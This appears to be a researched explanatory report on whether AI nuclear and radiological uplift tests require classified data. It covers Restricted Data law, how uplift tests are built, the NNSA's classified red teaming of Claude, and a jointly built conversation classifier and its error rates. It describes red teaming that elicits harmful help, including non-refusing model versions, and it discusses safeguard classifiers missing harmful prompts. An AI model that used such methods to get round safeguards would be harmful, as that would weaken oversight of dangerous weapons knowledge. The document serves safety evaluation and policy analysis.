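# Do Tests of AI for Nuclear and Radiological Weapons Risk Require Classified Data?

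## What nuclear secrecy covers and what an uplift test measures

Nuclear and radiological uplift tests measure how much an AI model could help someone build a nuclear weapon or a radiological device, which spreads radioactive material or exposes people to it without a nuclear explosion. "Uplift" is the ability to cause harm that a person gains from the model, beyond what they could do without it. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and governments run them too. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear arsenal and works against proliferation, has tested Anthropic's Claude models.

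Anyone who grades a model's answers needs to know the correct ones. US law keeps many of the correct answers about nuclear weapons secret, and anyone who passes them to an unauthorised person risks prison. Some people conclude that only government experts with security clearances can run a valid test. How far this is true depends on what the law covers and what a test has to establish.

### Restricted Data and the born-secret rule

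The U.S. legal category for nuclear secrets is Restricted Data. Section 11(y) of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* defines it as "all data concerning" three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

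Taken literally, this covers most of nuclear engineering. The breadth goes back to an earlier Act of 1946. According to Arvin Quist's history, *Security Classification of Information*, the first draft of that Act left basic nuclear science unrestricted and covered only the related technical information, but the two proved hard to separate. Congress restricted nearly everything and left officials to decide what to release.

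Information within the definition is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, without any official having to decide that it is. This is the born-secret rule (Quist's term is "born classified"). Quist points out that a private individual could work out something that falls under the Act and then lack the clearance to possess it. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. By Quist's account, the government has gone to court against an unwilling private party only once, over an article in *The Progressive* in 1979.

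On a strict reading of the Act, if a chatbot trained only on public text combines published physics into a correct and specific statement about weapon design, that statement is Restricted Data as soon as it appears, even if nobody at the company has ever seen a secret document. In practice, its status is less clear. The Department of Energy applies the Act through Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Under Part 1045, officials presume that new information within the definition is classified until the department's Director of Classification decides. If a private party generated the information outside any government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, and must do so in writing. Quist dates the first such decision, on a laser method of separating isotopes, to June 2001. He is uneasy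 about regulations that refer to officials "classifying" Restricted Data, because he reads the Act as giving them only the power to declassify it.

The criminal penalties apply to anyone who holds Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and discloses it. Under the U.S. Code, the maximum is life imprisonment if the person meant to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage.

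### What the government has released

The first major release of US nuclear information was the bombing of Hiroshima, which, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, revealed that a fission weapon was possible. Officials have since released much more, subject by subject. Title 42 of the U.S. Code requires them to judge whether publication would carry "undue risk to the common defense and security". The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had barred the release of anything that would "adversely affect" security, and Quist reads the 1954 change in wording as a deliberate loosening.

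The regulations include a section headed *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?*, with fourteen areas that officials presume open and six that they presume secret. The open areas include:

- basic science, fission physics among it
- civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, apart from enrichment technology
- the general effects of nuclear weapons
- general descriptions of how nuclear material production works

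The secret areas are:

- detailed designs of nuclear explosives, including retired ones
- the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, where weapons work is the main use for them
- the vulnerabilities of US weapons
- weapon deployments and performance
- the details of critical steps and components in material production
- features peculiar to military reactors

Officials can depart from these starting points in a particular case. Some open and secret areas differ only in their level of detail. For example, a general account of a production process is open, but the details of its critical steps are secret, so a model that keeps answering follow-up questions can move from open to secret information without changing the subject.

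When deciding whether to classify new information, the Director of Classification considers whether it would help terrorists develop a weapon, or significantly help a hostile state do so. The Director also considers whether the information is so widely known that classifying it would make the whole system look less credible. Any benefit to the public from publication counts against classification, and the Director cannot classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

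Leaking information does not declassify it, so the open literature (published, unclassified books, papers, reports and data) can contain information that is still legally secret. A person with access to Restricted Data who comes across such information must not confirm that it is secret or technically accurate, because confirming it can do more damage than its publication did. A cleared specialist who publicly marked an AI model's answers on weapon design as right or wrong would therefore be doing something very close to what the regulation forbids.

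In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a rule under which Part 1045 would lapse after five years unless the department renewed it. The department withdrew the rule on July 9 after adverse comments, but a matching proposal remains open, as the law firm Foley & Lardner noted in *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). The Act defines Restricted Data, so the definition would remain in force if Part 1045 lapsed.

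### Ordinary secrets and clearances

Most other US government secrets fall under a separate system that presidents set by executive order. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office described it in *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Under the order, information becomes secret only when an authorised official decides that it should. The order also contains the principle, which the Federation of American Scientists welcomed, that "No information may remain classified indefinitely". Restricted Data has no such limit, and Part 1045 prohibits its automatic declassification. A member of the public who wants an ordinary secret released can eventually appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. That panel has no authority over Restricted Data, for which the Department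 of Energy's own appeal decision is final.

An in-between category, Formerly Restricted Data, is still classified despite its name. It mainly covers the military use of nuclear weapons, and the Energy and Defense departments have agreed to protect it in much the same way as ordinary secrets.

In the debate over AI testing, a cleared expert is a specialist whom the government has authorised to see Restricted Data. The U.S. Code requires an investigation of the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and a finding that access will not endanger national security. The Department of Energy has its own names for these authorisations because "Top Secret" and similar clearances refer to other classified information. Its full authorisation is called Q. The lesser one, L, gives access only to Confidential Restricted Data, the lowest of three levels, and only to holders who need the information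 for their work, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule reproduced by FindLaw. A clearance from another agency, such as the Department of Defense, may speed up an application, according to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Foreign nationals are not eligible, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process*. Other governments can receive Restricted Data only under specific agreements.

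An AI company cannot grant any of these authorisations. It can hire people who already hold one, but they are not allowed to share what they know with uncleared colleagues.

### The parts of an uplift test

An uplift test starts with a description of the person or group that might misuse the model, called the threat actor. A state with its own laboratories, a small group with money and a few science graduates, and a lone amateur all lack different things, so an answer that is useless to one may be valuable to another. The tester then chooses tasks, such as answering technical questions or spotting errors in a plan. These stand in for parts of the work of building a weapon, because testers can't let volunteers build one. Testers always have to judge how well the tasks represent the real work.

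Elicitation is the effort to get the best answers the model can give. If testers do it half-heartedly, a capable model will look harmless. They may use a version that does not refuse, connect it to search and calculation tools, ask the same question many times, and have skilled people rephrase it. Much of this is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful help from a model.

Someone then has to mark the results against a trusted reference standard, which may be a written answer key, a scoring guide, or the judgement of a specialist who reads each response. Nuclear secrecy affects this part of the test most directly.

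The last part is a comparison with what the actor could do without the model. In the fullest version, testers give the same tasks to two groups of similar people, one with the model and one with only the internet and a library. If the group without the model succeeds at 20 percent of the tasks and the group with it at 30 percent, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Many tests have no comparison group. Testers grade only the model's own answers, which show what the model can do, and must infer the uplift from them.

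Errors in the reference standard distort the result. Suppose a marker accepts a share *s* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. If the true success rate is *p*, the marker records a rate of *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*, so the measured gap between the two groups is (*s* − *f*) times the true gap. A marker who accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones would record the 10-point uplift above as 6 points.

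That calculation assumes that wrong answers are equally convincing in both groups, but they may not be, because language models write fluently even when they are wrong. If the same marker accepts 40 percent of the wrong answers from the group with the model, and still 30 percent from the group without it, the measured uplift is 13 points. A marker with poor knowledge can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and it is hard to tell in advance which.

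### Accuracy, danger and added ability

A single score often combines judgements of whether an answer is accurate, whether it is dangerous, and whether it adds anything to what is already available. A correct explanation of how fission releases energy is harmless. If an accurate passage on a hazardous subject is already in university libraries, the model has added little, unless the reader could not have found or understood the passage alone. Some inaccurate answers would waste a would-be builder's time, while others contain a small error that a competent reader would easily correct.

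Each judgement requires different knowledge. To judge accuracy, the marker needs to know the correct answer. To judge danger, they need to know what obstacles the actor faces. To judge added ability, they need to know what the actor could find and understand without the AI.

Whether an output is Restricted Data is a separate legal question. The design details of a long-retired weapon can still be legally secret after decades in print, and a model that repeats them may add nothing. An output can also contain no Restricted Data and still give a terrorist real help, most clearly with radiological devices.

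### How nuclear and radiological weapons differ

A nuclear weapon needs special nuclear material, which is scarce, hard to make and usually guarded. A radiological device can use the kinds of radioactive material that hospitals, industry and research laboratories handle routinely. The U.S. Code classes much of this as byproduct material, a category that includes material made radioactive in reactors and particle accelerators. Designing a nuclear explosive is a specialised field whose details are largely secret, whereas ordinary training in medicine and industry covers the hazards and handling of radioactive sources. A nuclear explosion can destroy a city centre and kill tens of thousands of people, while a radiological device would more probably cause contamination, fear and a long, costly clean-up, with far fewer deaths.

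The definition of Restricted Data fits nuclear weapons much better than radiological ones. None of the six areas that officials presume secret deals with the dispersal of radioactive material. A literal reader could still stretch the definition to cover radioactive decay, because the Code defines an "atomic weapon" as a device that uses atomic energy, which includes energy from any "nuclear transformation". For radiological weapons, the law mainly protects the security arrangements around the material, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can restrict as "safeguards information" without classifying them. A test that mixes nuclear and radiological questions may therefore need secret answers for only some of them.

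There are three main positions on who can run a valid test. One is that only cleared government experts can, because nobody else can lawfully know which of a model's answers about weapons are right. The main opposing view is that specialists working from the open literature can grade those answers well enough to tell whether a model gives real help. Others argue that the hardest part of building a nuclear or radiological weapon is getting the material, so tests should concentrate on help with that, and secret weapons data matters much less.

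## The case that only cleared government experts can judge

The argument for leaving these tests to cleared experts rests on what a marker has to know and on what the law lets people hold. Officials and developers have mostly made it in fragments, in press statements and a presidential memorandum. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. The correct answers to the questions that matter most in building a nuclear weapon are secret.
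2. A marker who does not have those answers cannot tell a correct response from a wrong one that sounds right.
3. Nor can that marker tell which correct details would get a builder past a real obstacle.
4. Only the government may lawfully hold the secret data and any test results that reveal them.

If all four premises hold, nobody else can run a valid test of the most dangerous knowledge.

### False alarms and false reassurance

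On this argument, testers without security clearances will mark some harmless answers as dangerous, raising false alarms, and pass some dangerous answers as harmless, giving false reassurance.

If published sources disagree about a technical point and the true answer is secret, a marker working from the open literature would probably treat the most common published answer as correct. If that answer were wrong, the marker would record a dangerous success for a model that repeated it and a failure for a model that gave the true answer. Reading more public sources may not help, because the model learned from the same sources and may agree with the marker only because both have picked up the same error.

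The marker also has to know which correct details matter. A builder may be stuck on one problem, and a single sentence about it would help more than a hundred pages about everything else. People who have worked on weapons know where those problems are, and much of what they know is secret. Officials have written some of it down in classification guides, the detailed instructions on what is secret. The officials weigh how much a detail could help terrorists and hostile states, so the guides also show which details they thought valuable. Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires agencies to restrict even the unclassified guides to people who need them for their work.

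The two errors can occur together in one test. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of which would help someone build a weapon. A marker without the classified data flags 33 answers as dangerous, but 27 of those are harmless, and the marker misses 4 of the 10 dangerous ones. Nobody without the classified data can tell which of the marker's judgments are wrong.

Both errors can do harm, as Anthropic described when it explained a classifier it had built with the NNSA to automatically label conversations as worrying or harmless. An over-cautious system might refuse to help with ordinary nuclear engineering coursework, and a permissive one might help someone dangerous. False reassurance is hardest to correct when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone can then copy and run the model. Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI "Born Secret"?* that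 the developer cannot take such a release back.

### The legal trap for outside testers

An outsider who lacks the correct answers would run into legal problems by collecting a model's responses and asking an official which ones are right, even before the official replied.

The born-secret rule could cover the tester's notes as well as the model's response, if the notes repeat the response or explain why it is right. Part 1045 applies to anyone, with or without a clearance, who generates information that might be Restricted Data. Until an authorised person has reviewed a document, its holder must protect it at the highest level it might need. The Department of Energy must review it before anyone publishes it. Few universities or small research groups could store such material properly, and if they deleted it they would lose the evidence for their findings.

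Review can also be slow. If an agency finds no guidance that covers the material, the Director of Classification has 90 days to report a decision. In the meantime, the holder must treat the material as at least Secret. A developer could release another model during the wait.

Asking an official to mark the answers conflicts with the department's no-comment policy, which bans confirming suspected secrets in the open literature. The policy was still in force in August 2026, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data*. Officials have to stay silent about false statements as well as true ones, because if they corrected only the mistakes, their refusals to comment on the rest would indicate which answers were correct. An uncleared physicist can say that a response looks right but may not know whether it is, and a cleared physicist who does know cannot tell the tester.

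The rule refers to the open literature, and it is unclear whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts. Even if it doesn't, the tester would gain little, because a cleared expert would still be forbidden to disclose Restricted Data. The department accepts questions from the public about its classification policies, which it tries to answer within 60 days, and will review a document before publication, but neither procedure gives the tester scores for the chatbot's answers.

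A test that uses only public facts could still be classified. Part 1045 lets classifiers treat a statement as classified if it combines unclassified facts in a revealing way, which the regulations call classification by association. Under classification by compilation, a large collection of unclassified items can become classified because of how someone has selected or arranged them, or because the collection is so complete. A test with several hundred questions and a reliable answer key might qualify, even if every answer came from a published book, and so might a well-organised file of a model's best responses.

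A collection is classified as a compilation only if officials decide it should be, so most sets of physics questions are not at risk. But testers can't easily predict that decision without seeing the classification guides. They also can't avoid classification by removing the sensitive items, because classifiers never mark which parts of a compilation are secret.

### Settled law and open questions

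The government's power to classify private work is fairly well established. Aftergood (2007) explains in *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* that the government must ordinarily own or control information before it can classify it, but the Atomic Energy Act has no such limit. In 2001, the Department of Energy classified SILEX, a laser method that Australian scientists had developed privately. The owners did not contest the decision, according to Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter on government secrecy. Such cases have required a written decision since 1998, after public interest groups had criticised the whole idea of privately generated Restricted Data.

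Aftergood at first thought that SILEX was the only case of its kind. Secrecy News then published a correction, because the department's classification director knew of at least one more, which involved a similar laser technology. Both cases concerned an industrial process for enriching uranium, so neither is much of a guide to how officials would treat a paragraph written by a chatbot.

The courts have said very little. In the *Progressive* case of 1979, a magazine wanted to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had put together from interviews and public sources. The government argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". A federal district judge blocked publication with a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on it,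 and the decision does not bind other courts.

Zhang and Henderson, of Princeton University, think a court could apply the same reasoning to AI. They see a "high chance" of liability for nuclear information that a model produces, even if the model has only combined public sources. This is a bold prediction to base on one preliminary ruling. They also cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976. They say the government classified his work.

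Liability would depend partly on intent, because the offence that Zhang and Henderson discuss requires either an intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. In their reading, the *Progressive* judge inferred from the harmfulness of the information itself that the publisher had such reason. They suggest that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risk could likewise count against it. If they are right, outside testers might also risk liability, because they look for dangerous answers and record them.

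Zhang and Henderson suggest that if anyone can download a model and extract nuclear secrets from it, the model's weights may themselves be born secret. If a company keeps the weights and can filter what the model tells users, perhaps only the outputs are. No court has decided whether weights or outputs can be Restricted Data, who is "communicating" when a model answers a prompt, or how far the constitutional protection of free speech would limit the government.

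For now, a tester has to work with a broad statute, detailed regulations and almost no case law. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is "about to" break the Act, and Zhang and Henderson say the Secretary of Energy could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs. They want the government to publish clear thresholds for when these questions apply to a model, and to create a formal way for smaller developers, which lack the largest companies' contacts, to get government testing.

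### Who has held this view

NNSA officials have come closest to making the argument in public. In November 2024 the agency and Anthropic revealed they had been testing Claude together. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA counterterrorism and counterproliferation official, said in a statement that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation", according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, said the government had "unique expertise needed to evaluate AI systems for certain national security risks".

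Anthropic later explained that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information made such tests "challenging for a private company acting alone". OpenAI has also acknowledged that working without classified data limited its nuclear tests.

None of these statements goes as far as the full argument. Smith said her agency was well placed to "support" testing, and a task can be challenging for a company without being impossible. Both organisations also had interests at stake. The NNSA was taking on a new role, and Axios noted that AI companies were competing for government contracts. Still, a developer makes a concession when it says it cannot fully assess its own product, so the companies' admissions are somewhat more persuasive than the agency's praise of its own staff.

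### The October 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden made this view policy in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. It put the civilian AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in charge of the government's voluntary unclassified tests of new models. The tests were to cover subjects including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The memorandum expressly excluded only nuclear risk, "the assessment of which shall be led by DOE" (the Department of Energy).

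The department, acting mainly through the NNSA, had 120 days to seek to develop a way to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks. Its facilities had to be capable of "classified and unclassified tests, including using restricted data and relevant classified threat information". The memorandum therefore provided for tests that use Restricted Data but didn't require every test to use it. Threat information is a different kind of secret, and would presumably include intelligence about who wants a weapon and what they lack. Someone grading a model's answers could need that intelligence to judge whether an answer would remove a real obstacle, even if they knew the correct physics.

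Biden also asked for automated tests, a system for human red teaming, and secure and lawful ways to move companies' models into government facilities. The department was to complete its first evaluation within 180 days, and within 30 days of receiving the model. Where appropriate, testers were to modify the model to bring out its full ability.

The department also had to report to the President at least once a year, starting in July 2025. Each report was to cover the test results, any action needed to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data, and whether the methods were adequate. The White House asked both whether models created nuclear risks and whether the tests revealed a problem protecting secrets, since a model could raise either concern without the other.

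These instructions are no longer in force as of December 2026. On June 5, 2026, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says the old memorandum imposed "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers, but neither complaint concerns testing AI for nuclear risks.

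The public text of the new memorandum does not direct the Department of Energy to test models for nuclear or radiological risk. It directs the department and other agencies to form partnerships with companies to protect American AI, and these partnerships may include joint red-team exercises. A classified annex was due by early September and could contain instructions on testing models for nuclear risk. An executive order from the same month dealt specifically with cybersecurity, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) thought similar arrangements could emerge for nuclear, radiological and other weapons.

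Before the new memorandum, the Department of Energy's *AI* web page described the department as leading the government's nuclear and radiological tests of frontier models through the NNSA. The President's public order to do this work is no longer in force, and neither are its deadlines and yearly reporting requirements. The department can continue testing if it has the legal authority and developers agree, because the memorandum does not change agencies' statutory powers. The restrictions on who may hold Restricted Data also remain, because they come from the Atomic Energy Act.

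### What the argument does not claim

The argument applies only to questions whose answers are secret. Outsiders can still check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, how easily users can bypass those refusals, and how well the model explains published science. The argument is weakest for radiological devices, since little of the relevant knowledge is Restricted Data, although the 2024 memorandum made the NNSA responsible for both nuclear and radiological risks.

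The argument does not imply that a clearance is sufficient, either. A weapons specialist might know every correct answer but have little idea what an amateur could find online or how to get the best work out of a language model. A person could also accept all four premises and still think that today's models are harmless or have never been trained on a classified document.

The markers also don't have to be government employees. Contractors' staff can hold clearances, and Part 1045 allows an agency to appoint them as classifiers. Applicants can also seek access on the department's terms through its permit system, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*. The fourth premise is therefore accurate only if "the government" includes the people and organisations it authorises. Cleared specialists on a developer's own staff would still need the government's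 permission to use the secret data for marking.

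## What the classified tests of Claude involved and what was published

Anthropic chose roughly the arrangement this argument supports. NNSA staff tested Claude in secret and gave the company a summary, and the two organisations later built a safeguard together. Outsiders can learn a good deal from their public accounts about how they handled secrecy, but almost nothing about how much Claude could help someone build a weapon.

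### Red teaming in a Top Secret environment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, dates the formal partnership to February 2024. That April, the NNSA and the Department of Energy's national laboratories began evaluating Claude in a Top Secret environment. Anthropic says it was the first leading AI developer to take part in such a test.

NNSA staff first tested Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether people could misuse it, for example to develop weapons. Axios reported that Anthropic had prepared the model for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. NNSA staff later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. Axios described the work as a pilot that would run until February 2025 and said it was unclear whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. This partnership did continue, and Anthropic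 said in August 2025 that the evaluations were ongoing. In February 2026 the company still described the partnership in the present tense.

Moving the model into a classified environment keeps any answers that might be born secret off an ordinary commercial service's computers. The testers' questions could also be sensitive, because a specialist who keeps asking about one detail reveals that the detail matters. There, the testers can ask what they like and keep the answers.

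Neither organisation says in these accounts which threat actors the testers had in mind, what tasks they set, how hard they tried to get the best answers out of the model, or how they scored the results. Neither mentions a comparison group, so it is unclear whether the NNSA has ever measured uplift in the strict sense or only judged what Claude could produce.

Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. It may not have had much to share, because the NNSA was allowed to tell it so little.

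### What the NNSA told Anthropic

The Opus 4.6 system card is more than 200 pages long but has only one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk. Anthropic wrote that it does "not run internal evaluations for Nuclear and Radiological Risk". The company does not publish the NNSA's results, which it says help shape its safeguards. It says the agency "shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic" to protect sensitive information.

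Anthropic therefore probably cannot check how the NNSA scored Claude. If the NNSA reported that a new version was more worrying than the last, the company might not learn which answers had caused the concern, or whether the model's physics had improved or it had refused fewer questions. The NNSA's guidance may partly make up for this. For instance, the agency could tell Anthropic to watch a particular subject without explaining why.

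The sections on biology give more detail. Anthropic reported a trial in which people using the model did about twice as well on a creative biology task as people without it, although the expert judges did not generally think any single plan was likely to succeed. It also reported its red-teamers' criticism that the model presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence. Outside biologists can therefore dispute the trial's design or the company's interpretation of it, while nuclear specialists have nothing comparable to examine.

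Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 fell short of its CBRN-4 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross that threshold by being able to "substantially uplift moderately-resourced state programs". Only states have ever built nuclear weapons, so nuclear evidence ought to matter a great deal to this judgement, yet the detailed evidence in the system card comes from biology. For the nuclear part, readers have to trust Anthropic's interpretation of a summary of tests that the company did not see in full.

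This doesn't show that the NNSA tested badly. If the results contain Restricted Data, the public would get only a paragraph like this one, however careful the test was. Anthropic calls the partnership evidence of its "commitment to rigorous third-party testing". The testing may well have been rigorous, but outsiders can't confirm that without some way to check the unpublished results.

### A list that the NNSA could share

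After a year of red teaming, the partners began work on their classifier for nuclear conversations. They announced it in August 2025. By Anthropic's account, they built it as follows:

1. The NNSA used what it had learned from red teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators. These were signs that a conversation was about developing weapons and not about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
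2. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some worrying and some harmless.
4. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's labels were the right ones. Anthropic made changes, and the partners repeated the cycle.

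A risk indicator can be much less secret than the knowledge behind it. A weapons designer may know exactly which step most beginners fail at, and why, but to write an indicator, the designer only has to name a subject on which persistent questions deserve attention. Even that reveals something, as a classification guide does, which is presumably why the NNSA was careful about what it put in the list.

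Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations, and the NNSA could not give Anthropic classified material, so they used synthetic prompts that contained neither. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts and that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed they were invented to protect users' privacy. Anthropic found the technical work easier than "bridging the gap between a national security agency and a private AI company".

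The project is partial evidence against the strongest argument for using cleared experts. The company's own teams built and ran the classifier, and they needed the NNSA's knowledge only for the indicators, the example prompts and the check on the labels. But sorting conversations is easier than marking answers, because the classifier has to detect only that someone seems to be asking how to develop a weapon, not whether Claude's reply is correct. Its scores would be the same if Claude were useless to a weapon builder, so they do not measure uplift.

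The test was also partly circular, because both the indicators and the example prompts came from the NNSA. A high score shows that the classifier follows the agency's idea of a worrying conversation, but not that this idea covers everything a real weapon builder might ask, especially one trying to disguise their purpose. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the two sets overlapped or contained close variants of the same prompts, the score would be misleadingly high.

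### What the classifier's scores imply

Anthropic published three figures from this preliminary test. The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. It labelled the other 5.2 percent of harmful prompts harmless, which is a more dangerous mistake than flagging harmless ones. Axios at first reported that 5.2 percent as harmless conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected its story.

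Anthropic did not say how many prompts of each kind it used, but the proportion follows from the percentages. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so if *h* is the harmful share of the test set, the overall error rate of 3.8 percent must equal 5.2 percent of *h*:

*h* = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73 percent of the prompts were therefore harmful. In a set of 300, that would be roughly 219 harmful prompts and 81 harmless ones. The classifier missed about 11 of the harmful prompts.

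The headline accuracy of 96 percent is therefore a poor guide to the classifier's performance outside the test. If half the prompts had been harmful, the same classifier would have scored 97.4 percent. If only one in a thousand had been harmful, it would have scored above 99.9 percent while still missing one harmful prompt in twenty.

The finding of no false alarms is also weaker than it sounds, because the test included only 81 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of harmless conversations like these would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 81. At 95 percent confidence, the test therefore rules out only false-alarm rates above about 3.7 percent. With 219 harmful prompts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 91 to 97 percent.

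A false-alarm rate of 3.7 percent would be tolerable if most nuclear conversations were harmful, as they were in the test, but in real use the great majority are surely innocent. If 100 of every million conversations on nuclear subjects were harmful, a classifier with the reported detection rate would catch about 95 of them. The figure of 100 is invented, because nobody has published a real one. The table shows how many false alarms there would also be at three different false-alarm rates.

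| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Flagged conversations that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 percent | about 37,000 | about 1 in 390 |
| 0.1 percent | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.01 percent | about 100 | about 1 in 2 |

All three rates are compatible with an error-free result on 81 prompts. At the lowest rate, a small team could read every flagged conversation. At the highest rate, reviewers would spend nearly all their time on conversations with students and news readers, and a company that automatically blocked flagged conversations would turn away thousands of legitimate users. To show that the rate was below 0.1 percent, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts without an error, and about 30,000 to show that it was below 0.01 percent. Such prompts are easy to generate, but having NNSA specialists check the labels on 30,000 of them would take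 a lot of work.

### False alarms in real traffic

Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards, and soon found false alarms. The classifier flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, which had brought nuclear weapons into the news. A second tool, which had more context because it summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that synthetic prompts do not capture well.

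The company also reported that the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts from some of its own red-teamers, who were testing Claude and did not know that the classifier was running. This is only partly reassuring, because professional testers who are trying to provoke a system may write more obviously alarming prompts than a patient person with something to hide.

Anthropic says the classifier works well on real traffic, but did not say how many conversations were screened, how many were flagged or how many proved harmful. With those counts, outsiders could work out how many of the classifier's alarms were justified, but not how many harmful conversations it missed, because nobody knows how many there were. To estimate that, someone able to recognise a harmful conversation would have to read a large random sample of the unflagged ones.

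### The order to stop using Anthropic's technology

On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" and announced a six-month phase-out, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" the same day. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had refused to lift all its safeguards on military use of Claude because it was concerned about mass domestic surveillance and weapons that fire without human involvement.

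The two sides had argued over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, but their quarrel was not about the NNSA's tests. The Washington Post first reported the missile argument, and Salem (2026) includes it in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, the fullest account of what the order might mean for the agency. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in early March that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The statement Salem quoted did not mention the red teaming or the classifier.

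The order clearly covered ordinary use. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the NNSA's weapons laboratories, had been giving Claude to about 10,000 scientists and other staff, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*. It is less clear how the order applied to testing. An agency that examines a product for dangers does not rely on it as a laboratory's staff do, and the reasons for distrusting a supplier might even be reasons to test its products more. But testers cannot red-team Claude without running it, and Trump also wrote that the government "will not do business with them again".

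The phase-out period ended in late August 2026. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA appears to have said publicly whether the nuclear tests stopped, continued or resumed. Anthropic could keep using the classifier without the government's help, because the classifier runs on the company's own systems. But the company would lose the NNSA's advice on new warning signs and the agency's check on the labels.

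If the tests did stop, newer Claude models may have had no testing for nuclear risk, since Anthropic had no tests of its own in February. When a developer leaves this work to one agency, a dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons could end the only nuclear tests of a widely used model, even though nobody involved had complained about the tests. A developer that also kept a less authoritative test based on open literature could still test its models.

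### Nuclear risk in Anthropic's current policies

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy no longer has a threshold specifically for nuclear weapons. In the Opus 4.6 card of February 2026, the company still asked whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds "create, obtain, and deploy CBRN weapons", a category that includes nuclear and radiological weapons. The equivalent threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, covers only chemical and biological weapons, as does a second threshold, for help with novel weapons.

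The phrase "weapons development" appears elsewhere in version 3.4, in a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Such work could in principle include nuclear weapons research, but Anthropic says its evaluations for this threshold will focus on AI research for now.

The system cards have changed in the same direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, has sections on chemical and biological evaluations but none on nuclear or radiological risk, not even the single paragraph that appeared in February. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of the high-risk fields in which the company restricts the general-access model.

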